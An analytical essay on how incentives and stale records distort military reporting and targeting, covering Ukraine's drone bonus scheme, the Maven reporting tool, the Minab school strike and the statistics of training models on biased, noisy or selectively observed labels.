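In August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25. The next month, the reward for killing or injuring soldiers doubled and a prisoner became worth ten times as much as a kill, according to Digital State UA's government page *Drone Bonus Program*. The government can quickly steer hundreds of units by changing these point values. The reward for prisoners gives crews a reason to spare lives, and a prisoner is easier to verify than a death. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since extended the scheme from drone strikes to reconnaissance, ground robots, snipers and air defence.

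The points a crew can expect from an attack depend on the chance of a hit (p), the chance of filming it well enough (v) and the price (w):

expected points = p × v × w

Suppose a crew has a 50 per cent chance of hitting a tank and a 20 per cent chance of hitting a drone pilot, and could film either hit. An attack on the tank earns 4 points on average, and an attack on the pilot earns 5. If the pilot works from a cellar, where a second drone could film only half of the hits, the average for attacking him falls to 2.5 and the crew earns more by attacking the tank. The crew may therefore choose the less important target without anyone lying. South Vietnam's coastal patrols faced the same kind of choice.

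Changes in rewards make trends harder to interpret. Digital State UA says Ukrainian units reported more than 18,000 soldiers "eliminated" by drones in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. Part of that rise could come from the higher reward, and part from extra drones, better filming or more Russian infantry in the open. Similarly, if reported tank hits fall after the reward for hitting a tank is reduced, an analyst can't conclude that Russia has fewer tanks at the front.

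Many events never produce a usable video. Jamming may cut the picture before the drone arrives, or no second drone may be free to film the result. A wounded man may die hours later in a dugout. A Russian patrol may stay under cover because it fears drones, which is an important effect of the campaign but leaves nothing to film. Crews also have little reason to submit footage of a miss or of an attack on the wrong people. According to the website of the President of Ukraine, drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in a year and each strike was recorded. That total does not give the number of attempts.

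Official statements do not make clear whether this footage is used to train AI models. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, has said it yields "high-quality data from the battlefield", which could be used for training or for ordinary analysis. The president's office mentions verifying hits and running the points system. Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, links to a January story about Ukraine providing sensitive military data to train AI made by Palantir, the company behind Maven. It is therefore plausible that some combat footage is used to train models, but this does not show that the points videos are. If they were, the models would learn mainly from successful attacks that someone filmed.

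### Reports that software compiles

Terrill describes a reporting tool inside Maven, the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), which all US Marine Corps units have had to use to report their operations since 7 July 2026. Marines used to write situation reports as documents, which staffs compiled and shared between commands. Now they enter separate data points, and AI tools combine these into a dashboard that commanders can see almost live. By this account, the AI assembles what Marines have typed but does not decide what happened or write the original report.

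A shared database that kept every version could still have prevented some of the distortion in the My Lai reports, because the division could have seen that the brigade's entry did not match the task force's. Software could also have flagged any report with many enemy dead and few captured weapons. But a dashboard would have shown no deaths among women and children in B Company's operation, because that is what the company's commander reported.

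Terrill describes no step at which anyone outside the unit compares an entry with other evidence. The officials he quotes promise speed and less paperwork, not greater accuracy. Speed has a drawback, because people have usually had the least time to check the newest reports. Structured entries also leave out anything for which the form has no field, as the Hamlet Evaluation System did. If AI wrote a prose summary, it could state a doubtful entry as fact. A reviewer would need to see the entries behind each sentence, and a reviewer from the same unit would have the same interest in a good result as the people who made the entries.

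### One rule, ten thousand reports

Software can spread one error across many reports. If a program mistakes old wrecks for new kills, it will do so wherever it runs, and collecting more reports will not average the mistake away. The gunships' 40-millimetre rule in Vietnam similarly affected more than 10,000 claims in one season, whereas an optimistic adviser could distort the grades of only about fifty hamlets. A shared error is easier to correct, though. Seventh Air Force used one test at Bien Hoa to re-estimate a whole season of claims. No test could have done this for body counts, because commanders had inflated them by different amounts.

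Automation helps most by preventing people from inventing events or altering a report on its way up, and does much less to correct a poor choice of what to count. The sensors on the trail could detect trucks, but the purpose of the bombing was to keep supplies from troops in the South, and supplies also travelled by river. In February 1971 MACV noted that the sensors on Route 110A, which it used to measure truck traffic into Cambodia, had detected 11 vehicles. It thought the enemy was probably moving much of his cargo down the river instead.

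Gaps in automatic data are also easy to mistake for a lack of enemy activity. An adviser who has not visited a hamlet can say so, but a road without sensors looks the same on a screen as a road without trucks. When South Vietnamese troops entered Laos that month, they found many more roads than the Americans had known about, some invisible from the air.

Sensors also gave the enemy a way to send false reports to the Americans, which the Viet Cong could hardly have done with body counts. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the sensors. Nalty suggests they may also have played recordings of truck engines. Anyone who found a microphone in the jungle could use such a recording to make a false convoy appear on the screens in Thailand.

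## Keeping stored records current: the Minab school strike

During the Vietnam War, the daily figures for American deaths included only the deaths that units had already reported. If 50 men died on a Monday and headquarters had heard about 30 of them by evening, Monday's figure would be 30. That would be an accurate count of the reports received, and it would mislead people only if they later took it for the day's total deaths without adding the other 20.

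A record of a building can go wrong in the same way, but over years instead of days. An analyst correctly records that a building belongs to a naval base. The navy moves out, a school moves in, and nobody updates the entry. Unlike an inflated body count, which could benefit a battalion commander, this mistake benefits nobody, so looking for motives to exaggerate won't uncover it.

### The strike and its death toll

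On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. Some parents had already reached the school when it collapsed.

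The first counts of the dead were low for the same reason as the daily figures in Vietnam. By evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too few. Later counts differ on the total and on the number of children. Most came from Iranian officials or state media, including those in NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), The New York Times (2026), The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The group Femena gave another count when it republished Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months identifying victims from public information.

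| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, 28 February | at least 108 | – |
| Iranian state media, 1 March | about 150 | – |
| Iranian officials, in NPR | at least 165 | most |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| Femena, introducing Mohammadi | 168 | 110 students |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars | 157–168 | at least 123 |

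Airwars has the best-supported range because it has named 157 of the dead, 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults. If its upper limit of 168 deaths is right, at most 134 children died. The figure of 168 children probably came from someone mistaking the total number of dead for the number of children. Femena's edition contains a similar error, giving 167 students killed in its headline and 110 in its introduction.

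By the summer the Iranian government was using 168 as a symbol. The national football team wore the number on pins at the World Cup, and Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". That gives officials a reason not to revise the number up or down.

### How the building changed

Journalists dated the changes at the site by comparing satellite images, so this part of the account doesn't depend on anonymous officials. The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times found that a fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post, working with outside experts, dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and someone had marked a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls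 blue and pink.

An image from December 2025, two months before the strike, shows people playing in the yard, according to a CNN report as summarized by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). The school's exact opening date is still unclear.

The rest of the base was still in use, and American missiles hit it the same day. An accurate record therefore had to distinguish the school from the buildings around it. A single entry for the whole compound could have described the base correctly and still led to the school being destroyed.

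### What the target database said

Much less is certain about the American records. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and nearly everything known about the database comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that responsibility for this building's entry probably belonged to either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

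People briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA's data labelled the school as a military target and that Central Command officers used those data to set the missile's coordinates. Sources differ about the exact label. One of the Post's sources said the building was recorded as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says the military had classified the building as a naval facility.

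The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems with the system.

One analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the target database. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, adding that the analyst had identified the building as a school. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the main entry.

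The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the separate entrances and the play area. If the report is right, a more recent photograph might not have saved the school unless someone also checked whether the label still matched the picture.

The same thing had happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had relied on old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that year that "database maintenance" had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

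### Warnings that commanders could bypass

The Minab record seems to have carried a warning. Citing CNN's account of 7 July, Xinhua reports that both MIDB and MARS carried clear warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. They did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on the same CNN report.

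CNN's sources described constant pressure from senior Pentagon officials to supply targets quickly, both before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts therefore updated the most urgent records first, such as those for missile launchers and aircraft. This order made sense because these weapons could hurt American forces, and their recorded locations go out of date quickly as they move. The mistake was that commanders later approved strikes on less urgent targets whose records nobody had updated.

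The number of targets supplied measures effort, as did the number of boats searched off South Vietnam. An analyst who rechecks an old entry may have to take a target off the list. When there is pressure for more targets, checking can look like a failure to produce them.

There were other chances to catch the error. Central Command could request target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* for the news site Semafor, reports that people would also normally review a planned target in the last 24 to 48 hours. They could send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images, but a reviewer who saw only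 the old information had little reason to find anything odd.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the centre then stopped its work on updating the list. Nobody has shown that an updated list would have included the Minab school, but a search for schools near known bases might well have found it. Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

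Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's account is correct, it strengthens that argument, because commanders would have known that the records needed checking.

### The unreleased inquiry

After an attack, the military normally makes a battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the attack hit and the result. For the Minab strike, the first two stages, which cover the basic facts, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had struck the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered the third stage as of early July, according to Cohen, whose sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

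Officials disagree about the reason. One told Cohen that the separate formal inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another source said they could have. A third-stage assessment in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. It angered the White House, and the DIA's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat. If so, the incentive that produced inflated body counts in Vietnam may now be discouraging the Pentagon from making some assessments.

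A general from outside Central Command led the formal inquiry and reportedly submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept it for further examination, and Cohen's sources say only a handful of officers could see the interviews, although other commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late September the Pentagon had still not released them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had by then testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which falls short of formally accepting responsibility.

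### How much did AI contribute?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who build target lists. They said the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. By their account, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it already knew about. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the analysts could. That seems too generous, since software that can read only the target database would repeat any errors in it.

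Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, a Lawfare article, Crootof (2026) blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, including its decision to scrap policies and about 166 posts meant to reduce civilian harm. But she also argues that AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale, and can make people too confident in the results.

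Bloomberg's sources went further in September. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their account that the inquiry found a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, the wrong label, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Their account deserves more weight on what the inquiry found because they were familiar with its findings, whereas Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike. However, their account doesn't explain how relying on AI led anyone to miss the school.

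The accounts are easier to compare if the failure is split into parts. Let N be the number of targets struck, s the share whose records wrongly describe them as military, and c the chance that a reviewer catches such an error before the strike. Then

expected wrongful strikes = N × s × (1 − c)

Suppose 2 per cent of records are wrong and reviewers catch nine errors in ten. If the military strikes 1,000 targets, it should expect two wrongful strikes. If software helps it strike 3,000 targets from the same database in the same time, and hurried reviewers catch only half of the errors, it should expect 30. The analyst's note from 2019 shows that the record for the Minab building was already out of date by then, so AI did not put the false label on it. But AI may have increased the number of targets struck and reduced the share of errors that reviewers caught.

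Belgrade shows that this kind of mistake can happen without AI, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI in Minab. The history of the database entry would help settle the question by showing when the building was added to the list and whether a person or Maven, the military's targeting software, proposed it for this campaign. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets and coordinates during the planning, but a former senior defence official would be surprised if the site wasn't already on a list.

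A record of what the reviewers saw would be even more useful. If Maven copied the building's label from the database but left out the warning, the software contributed directly to the failure. If the warning was on the screen and an officer dismissed it, the fault was mainly the officer's or that of whoever was pressing him for targets.

Finally, independent analysts could take a random sample of the first day's targets and compare error rates and review times with those of a slower campaign. If Maven's users missed more errors even with the same time per target, that would suggest they trusted the software too much. If they missed more only when rushed, the pace would be the likelier cause. None of the data needed for this comparison is public. The agencies that supplied the target data, the command that used it and Maven's supporters each have reasons to prefer a particular explanation,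 and readers usually can't tell which group an anonymous source belongs to.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command has responded by using AI more. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and follow stricter procedures for rechecking planned targets before a strike.

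Checks like these could probably have caught the Minab error, because the evidence was in satellite images and public listings. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If it flags a building as a school and nobody changes the main entry, the flag could have no more effect than the analyst's note did in 2019.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 30 of 3,000 targets have wrong records, and the software flags 27 of them along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewers would then have about 175 flags to examine, and only about one in six would be a real error. That is far less work than examining all 3,000 records, but hurried officers might get used to dismissing flags, and they might not check the three wrong records that the software missed. An enemy could also mislead the software by labelling a barracks as a school on a public map, so a flag should lead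 to a closer look rather than determine whether the record is wrong.

### Record dates, links and stops

The easiest check is to date every record by the newest evidence about what the building is for. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times, so a "last reviewed" field could have shown a recent date next to an old mistake. A useful record would also name the person who examined the evidence and state what that person concluded. It would date the location separately, because a building's coordinates can stay correct for decades while its use changes.

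Even slow change adds up. If a share h of listed buildings changes use each year, the share of records that are wrong after t years, with no updates, is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If h is 1 per cent, almost 10 per cent of ten-year-old records are wrong, or about 290 in a list of 3,000. If someone has checked every record within the past month, at most two or three are wrong. Not every new use is civilian. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but an army could estimate the real rate by rechecking a random sample of old entries. A mobile missile launcher would need a much shorter limit, because its recorded position may be wrong within hours.

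Links between databases would address a different failure, because in Minab someone already had the right information. When an analyst noted in any intelligence tool that a building's use had changed, the software could automatically mark the main entry as disputed and alert the agency responsible for it. The analyst would not need authority to rewrite the entry, and a mistaken note would only take time to check.

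CNN reported that the warnings in the databases were easy to bypass. With a stop, the software would instead block overdue or disputed targets from being passed on for approval. A senior officer could override the block only by signing for that one target and giving a reason that inspectors could read later. Commanders could reasonably object that a stop might let a missile launcher escape while it was preparing to fire. That is a good argument for a fast override for weapons that pose an immediate threat, but it is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, especially when, as at Minab, the military had weeks of planning in which to look at a new photograph.

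## Training a model on field reports

A false entry about a building in a target database can mislead anyone who looks up that building. If developers train a model on the entry, the error can also affect the model's output for every similar building. Correcting the database later does not correct the model, so developers have to retrain it without the false example.

Suppose an army wants software that predicts whether an operation will succeed. For each past operation, the developers have the circumstances, x, such as the terrain, the unit and the tactic, and the unit's report, r, which is 1 if the unit reported success and 0 if it reported failure. They don't have the actual outcome, y. Training can only match x to r, so with enough examples the model learns P(r = 1 | x), the chance that a unit in those circumstances reports success. A planner wants P(y = 1 | x), the chance that the operation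 succeeds, and will probably read the model's output as that.

A simple equation links the two:

P(r = 1 | x) = (1 − m) × P(y = 1 | x) + f × P(y = 0 | x)

Here m is the share of successes that units report as failures, and f, the false-success rate, is the share of failures they report as successes. Both can vary with x. Units have little reason to hide a success, so the examples below assume m is zero.

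The field reports describe the right thing, but some of them are false. The hospital software had a different problem, since it learned from accurate bills that measured the wrong thing.

### Random and slanted errors

Some false labels are accidents. Suppose clerks enter the wrong outcome for one operation in five, whatever the operation. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a result from 1988 showing that such errors do not, on average, change which of two models looks better. If a model is wrong about a share R of cases, and accidents flip a share η of the labels (less than half), the model will disagree with this share of the labels:

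η + R × (1 − 2η)

When 20 per cent of labels are wrong (η = 0.2), a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time disagrees with 26 per cent of the labels, and one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time disagrees with 32 per cent. Both models look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks first. The number of examples needed to guarantee a good model grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so developers need nine times as many when 40 per cent of labels are wrong as when 20 per cent are.

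Errors that follow the reporters' incentives are more harmful, because f then varies with circumstances and the model learns that variation as if it were a difference in results. Missing cases are a separate problem, because an operation that nobody reports has no label and the model learns only from reported operations.

### Two tactics

In an invented example of slanted reports, tactic P is a ground raid and tactic Q is a night air strike on a forest. A second company visits the site of the raid the next day, so a false claim about it is risky. Nobody visits the forest after the strike.

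| | Tactic P | Tactic Q |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Share of failures reported as successes | 10% | 40% |
| Reported success rate | 55% | 64% |
| Reported success rate if f were 25% for both | 62.5% | 55% |

Of 100 strikes using tactic Q, 40 succeed, but the crews also report 24 of the failures as successes, for a total of 64. Of 100 raids using tactic P, 50 succeed and the units falsely claim another 5, for a total of 55. A model trained on these reports therefore ranks Q above P, although P succeeds more often and 76 per cent of the reports on Q are true.

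If both groups reported a quarter of their failures as successes, P would still lead, but the gap between the tactics would shrink from 10 points to 7.5. If P's false-success rate were 10 per cent, the ranking would reverse once Q's rate exceeded 25 per cent.

Collecting more reports makes the army less likely to choose P, the better tactic. With 100 reports on each tactic, P comes out ahead by chance about one time in ten, but with 1,000 on each, that happens about once in 50,000.

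Adding information about each operation can also do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that an extra variable either improves a prediction or makes no difference. That view assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose a commander's patrols succeed 40 per cent of the time throughout his tour. He reports 10 per cent of the failures as successes at first, and half of them in his last month, when a promotion board is about to meet. His reported success rate rises from 46 to 70 per cent. A model given the date will predict that patrols are much more successful at the end of a tour, and a planner might save the hardest ones for then. A model without the date could not pick up this false pattern.

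If an analyst knows f, the correction is easy. Rearranging the equation gives

true success rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f)

For P this is (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 50 per cent. For Q it is (0.64 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 40 per cent. But an analyst cannot work out f from the reports alone. Q's 64 per cent could also come from honest crews using a tactic that works 64 per cent of the time, or from crews whose strikes always fail and who report 64 per cent of them as successes. An analyst who assumes that f is 25 per cent for both tactics gets 40 per cent for P and 52 per cent for Q, which still wrongly ranks Q above P. An army has to get f from outside the reports, for example by checking a random sample of them against better evidence.

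### Methods for learning from noisy labels

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) turned this kind of correction into a general training method. The method allows different error rates for true successes and true failures, and the paper proved that a model trained on labels containing these errors could still come close to the best available one.

The first method changes how much each report counts. When crews never hide a success, a reported success counts once. A reported failure counts as 1/(1 − f) failures and also removes f/(1 − f) successes, to make up for the failures hidden among the reported successes. For tactic Q, with f at 40 per cent, the 36 reported failures count as 60 and remove 24 of the 64 reported successes, which leaves the true totals of 40 successes and 60 failures.

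The second method changes the threshold instead of the counts. If Q truly worked half the time, crews would report success 70 per cent of the time, so software should predict success for Q only when the reported rate is above 70 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues achieve this by giving some training mistakes more weight than others. In this case, a mistake about a reported failure would have a weight of 0.7 and one about a reported success 0.3. On one artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

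Both methods depend on the error rates. The proofs assume that the developers know these rates, and in the experiments the researchers tuned them on data they had set aside. If an army tuned the rates by how well the model predicted other field reports, it would choose the rates that best reproduced the crews' claims.

The methods also assume that every failure has the same chance of becoming a reported success, but the chance is 10 per cent for one of the two tactics and 40 per cent for the other. An analyst could correct each tactic separately, but an army with fifty units and twenty tactics might need a thousand different rates, one for each pairing of unit and tactic.

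No correction exists for some cases. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates, m and f, to add up to less than 100 per cent in every kind of case, so that each label still contains some information about the truth. A commander who claims success after every operation has an m of zero and an f of 100 per cent. His reports are the same whatever happened, and the correction formula would divide by zero.

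Recent work focuses more on errors that depend on the individual case. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) repeated its corruption process ten times. The errors fell on different examples each time when the chance of an error depended only on an example's class, but tended to recur on the same examples when it depended on the example itself. If errors in field reports recur in this way, a second crew with the same incentives would mostly repeat the first crew's errors, and a majority vote among crews would not remove them.

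Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) found in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* that such errors can defeat methods designed to resist false labels. One of these methods, Co-Teaching, assumes that false labels are harder for a model to fit than true ones, so it trains on the examples that fit easily. The researchers tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles that they had labelled with other software. In one set, the labels were wrong because the labelling software was poor. In two others, they were wrong because the software had labelled grainy or low-contrast copies of the photographs.

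| Source of the false labels | Share of labels wrong | Accuracy with Co-Teaching | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor labelling software | 47.8% | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Low-contrast copies | 47.3% | 42.8% | 59.1% |
| Grainy copies | 49.2% | 44.9% | 60.6% |

The share of wrong labels was nearly the same in all three sets, but Co-Teaching did much worse than ordinary training in the last two. The labelling software had mislabelled many different things in the grainy copies as frogs. These errors formed a pattern that a model could easily learn, so Co-Teaching could keep them and discard true labels that did not fit the pattern.

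Something similar could happen with field reports. If most units in a province claim that their failed ambushes succeeded, a rare honest report of failure will look like the mistake, and software that removes odd labels may discard it. The photographs can't show how often this would happen, because they were labelled by software rather than by people with careers to protect.

Invented events are harder to deal with than false outcomes. An officer who calls a failed ambush a success changes only the label, but one who makes up a firefight also invents the circumstances. Diochnos cites a result by Kearns and Li that no method can guarantee an error below 10 per cent if an adversary can replace about 9 per cent or more of the examples with whole examples of his own. If the adversary can change only the labels, learning can remain possible in theory even when he gets the chance to change almost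 half of them.

These limits describe a worst case, in which someone chooses the false data to defeat the model. An enemy who plays recorded truck engines into a microphone might do this, but an officer who files false reports to please his colonel does not. The more hopeful result for false labels also assumes that some available rule would correctly predict every true outcome, which seems unlikely for battles.

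### When outcomes depend on where someone acted

Even if every report were true, the reported cases could still be a poor guide to the rest. An army often learns what a building contained only if it strikes or searches it. Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which ones become known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases him. Medicine has an older term, verification bias, for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, so a method can look more or less accurate than it would if everyone had the test.

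Suppose that 100 buildings look the same in an army's records and 60 of them hold weapons. A commander chooses 50 to strike using an informant's advice, which never enters the records, and 45 of those turn out to hold weapons. A model trained on these results, all honestly reported, will estimate that a building like these has a 90 per cent chance of holding weapons. A planner who relies on that estimate to choose further strikes among the other 50 buildings will be wrong about 70 per cent of the time, because only 15 of them hold weapons.

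The commander's private knowledge makes this hard to correct. An analyst can adjust for a difference between the struck and unstruck buildings, such as size, if the records show it, but these records contain nothing about the informant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who may also know things that the data leave out. When they do, it can give only a partial answer under one set of assumptions about how serious errors are.

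Often the data support only a range. From the strikes alone, the army knows that 45 of the 100 buildings held weapons and 5 did not, so the total lies between 45 and 95. If inspectors then search 20 of the unstruck buildings and find weapons in 6, the range narrows to between 51 and 81. If they chose the 20 at random, they can also estimate that about 9 of the remaining 30 hold weapons, which gives a total of 60, the true number. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the risk of rare, severe losses and works out which unseen outcomes are most worth discovering.

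Inspection cannot supply every missing outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that occur only if someone acts. An unsearched building either holds weapons or doesn't, and a later search may show which. But if nobody carried out a raid, it has no result for later inspection to find.

Experts can estimate outcomes that nobody observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose recovery could not be observed because of decisions about their treatment. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes and treats the experts' estimates as imperfect. Officers could estimate the results of raids that never took place, but the estimates should not come from the officers who wanted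 to carry out those raids.

### Feedback loops

Once commanders follow a model, its recommendations also affect which outcomes are reported later. If the army in the first example uses only tactic Q, it gets no new reports on tactic P. Better radios might then raise P's true success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, but retraining on new reports would not reveal the change.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this can happen even if nothing in the world changes. Its example is a lender who sees repayments only from people who get loans, though every applicant would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number. Raising it makes a tenth of the applicants look safer and the other nine-tenths look riskier. If the lender could see every outcome, the best setting would be zero, which treats everyone alike. But if the number starts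 slightly above zero, only the favoured tenth get loans. They all repay, and retraining pushes the number as high as it can go. The lender then rejects the other nine-tenths with great confidence, although they would also have repaid.

Their remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them within a plausible range. In a simulated loan market, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. The guarantee improves as the range narrows, so an army would still need some independent information about the places it does not go.

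### Predictive policing in Oakland

The best-known studies of feedback concern software used to decide where police patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use, which they made by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's residents. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them.

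The researchers then ran Oakland's records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large seller of such software. For every day of 2011, the algorithm used the crimes police had already recorded to forecast the crime rate in each square of a map. It mostly flagged squares where police had already made many arrests. Extra policing in those squares would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac concluded that the software was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

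The first result came from biased records alone. A simulation then added feedback by assuming that police found 20 per cent more crime in every square the algorithm flagged. The extra crimes went into the next day's data, and the gap between the forecasts for flagged and unflagged squares grew.

The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. The 20 per cent was also an assumption. The simulation therefore shows what this algorithm does if patrols find more crime wherever they go, but not that Oakland's patrols would have found more. The comparison with real drug use is also open to doubt, since it applies national survey rates to one city. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, replies that the feedback result doesn't depend on those estimates. This seems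 right, because the extra discoveries would make the records unrepresentative even if they were representative to begin with.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models the same loop mathematically as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Even when the districts have nearly equal crime rates, of 10 and 11 per cent, all patrols eventually go to one district.

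The lopsided result can take a very long time to develop. If the urn starts with equal numbers and chance plays no part, the balls for the quieter district must increase about a thousandfold before the busier one gets even two-thirds of the patrols. Software that always sends the patrol to the top-ranked district would produce the same result almost at once. The speed of the loop therefore depends heavily on how people turn the forecasts into orders.

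The researchers correct the data by discarding a larger share of records from the district that gets more patrols. Suppose one district gets 800 of 1,000 patrols and has a crime rate of 11 per cent, while the other gets 200 and has a rate of 10 per cent. The patrols find 88 crimes in the first district and 20 in the second. If the police keep 20 per cent of the records from the first district and 80 per cent from the second, they have about 18 and 16, which is close to the true ratio of 11 to 10. This works only if both districts still get some patrols and all patrols report honestly.

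### From police patrols to war

Several of these assumptions fail in war, with different effects. The urn model keeps crime rates fixed, but an enemy can leave a district that fills up with soldiers. Patrols would then find less there, and the model would send some of them elsewhere. A strike, unlike a patrol, may also destroy what it finds. If crews correctly report a target as destroyed, it comes off the list, which works against a runaway loop. It also comes off the list if they wrongly report it as destroyed.

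War also differs from policing in the independent evidence available. Police hear about many burglaries from the victims, even in areas they seldom patrol. Drug possession rarely has a victim who will call, which makes Oakland's drug arrests unusually prone to a feedback loop. In a war, villagers may have fled or be too frightened to report anything, but an army may have satellites and intercepted messages covering places where it has no troops.

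The policing studies also leave out exaggerated reports. They treat the recorded crimes as real and examine which crimes the police find. In a war, the same loop could include operations that crews falsely reported as successes. If a model recommended a tactic because crews exaggerated its results, those crews would carry out more operations and write more of the reports used in the next round of training.

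None of the studies cited here measured how much false reports, missing outcomes or feedback distort a trained military system in use. The closest evidence is Dell and Querubin's study of hamlet grades and air strikes, but the program that calculated those grades did not learn from results.

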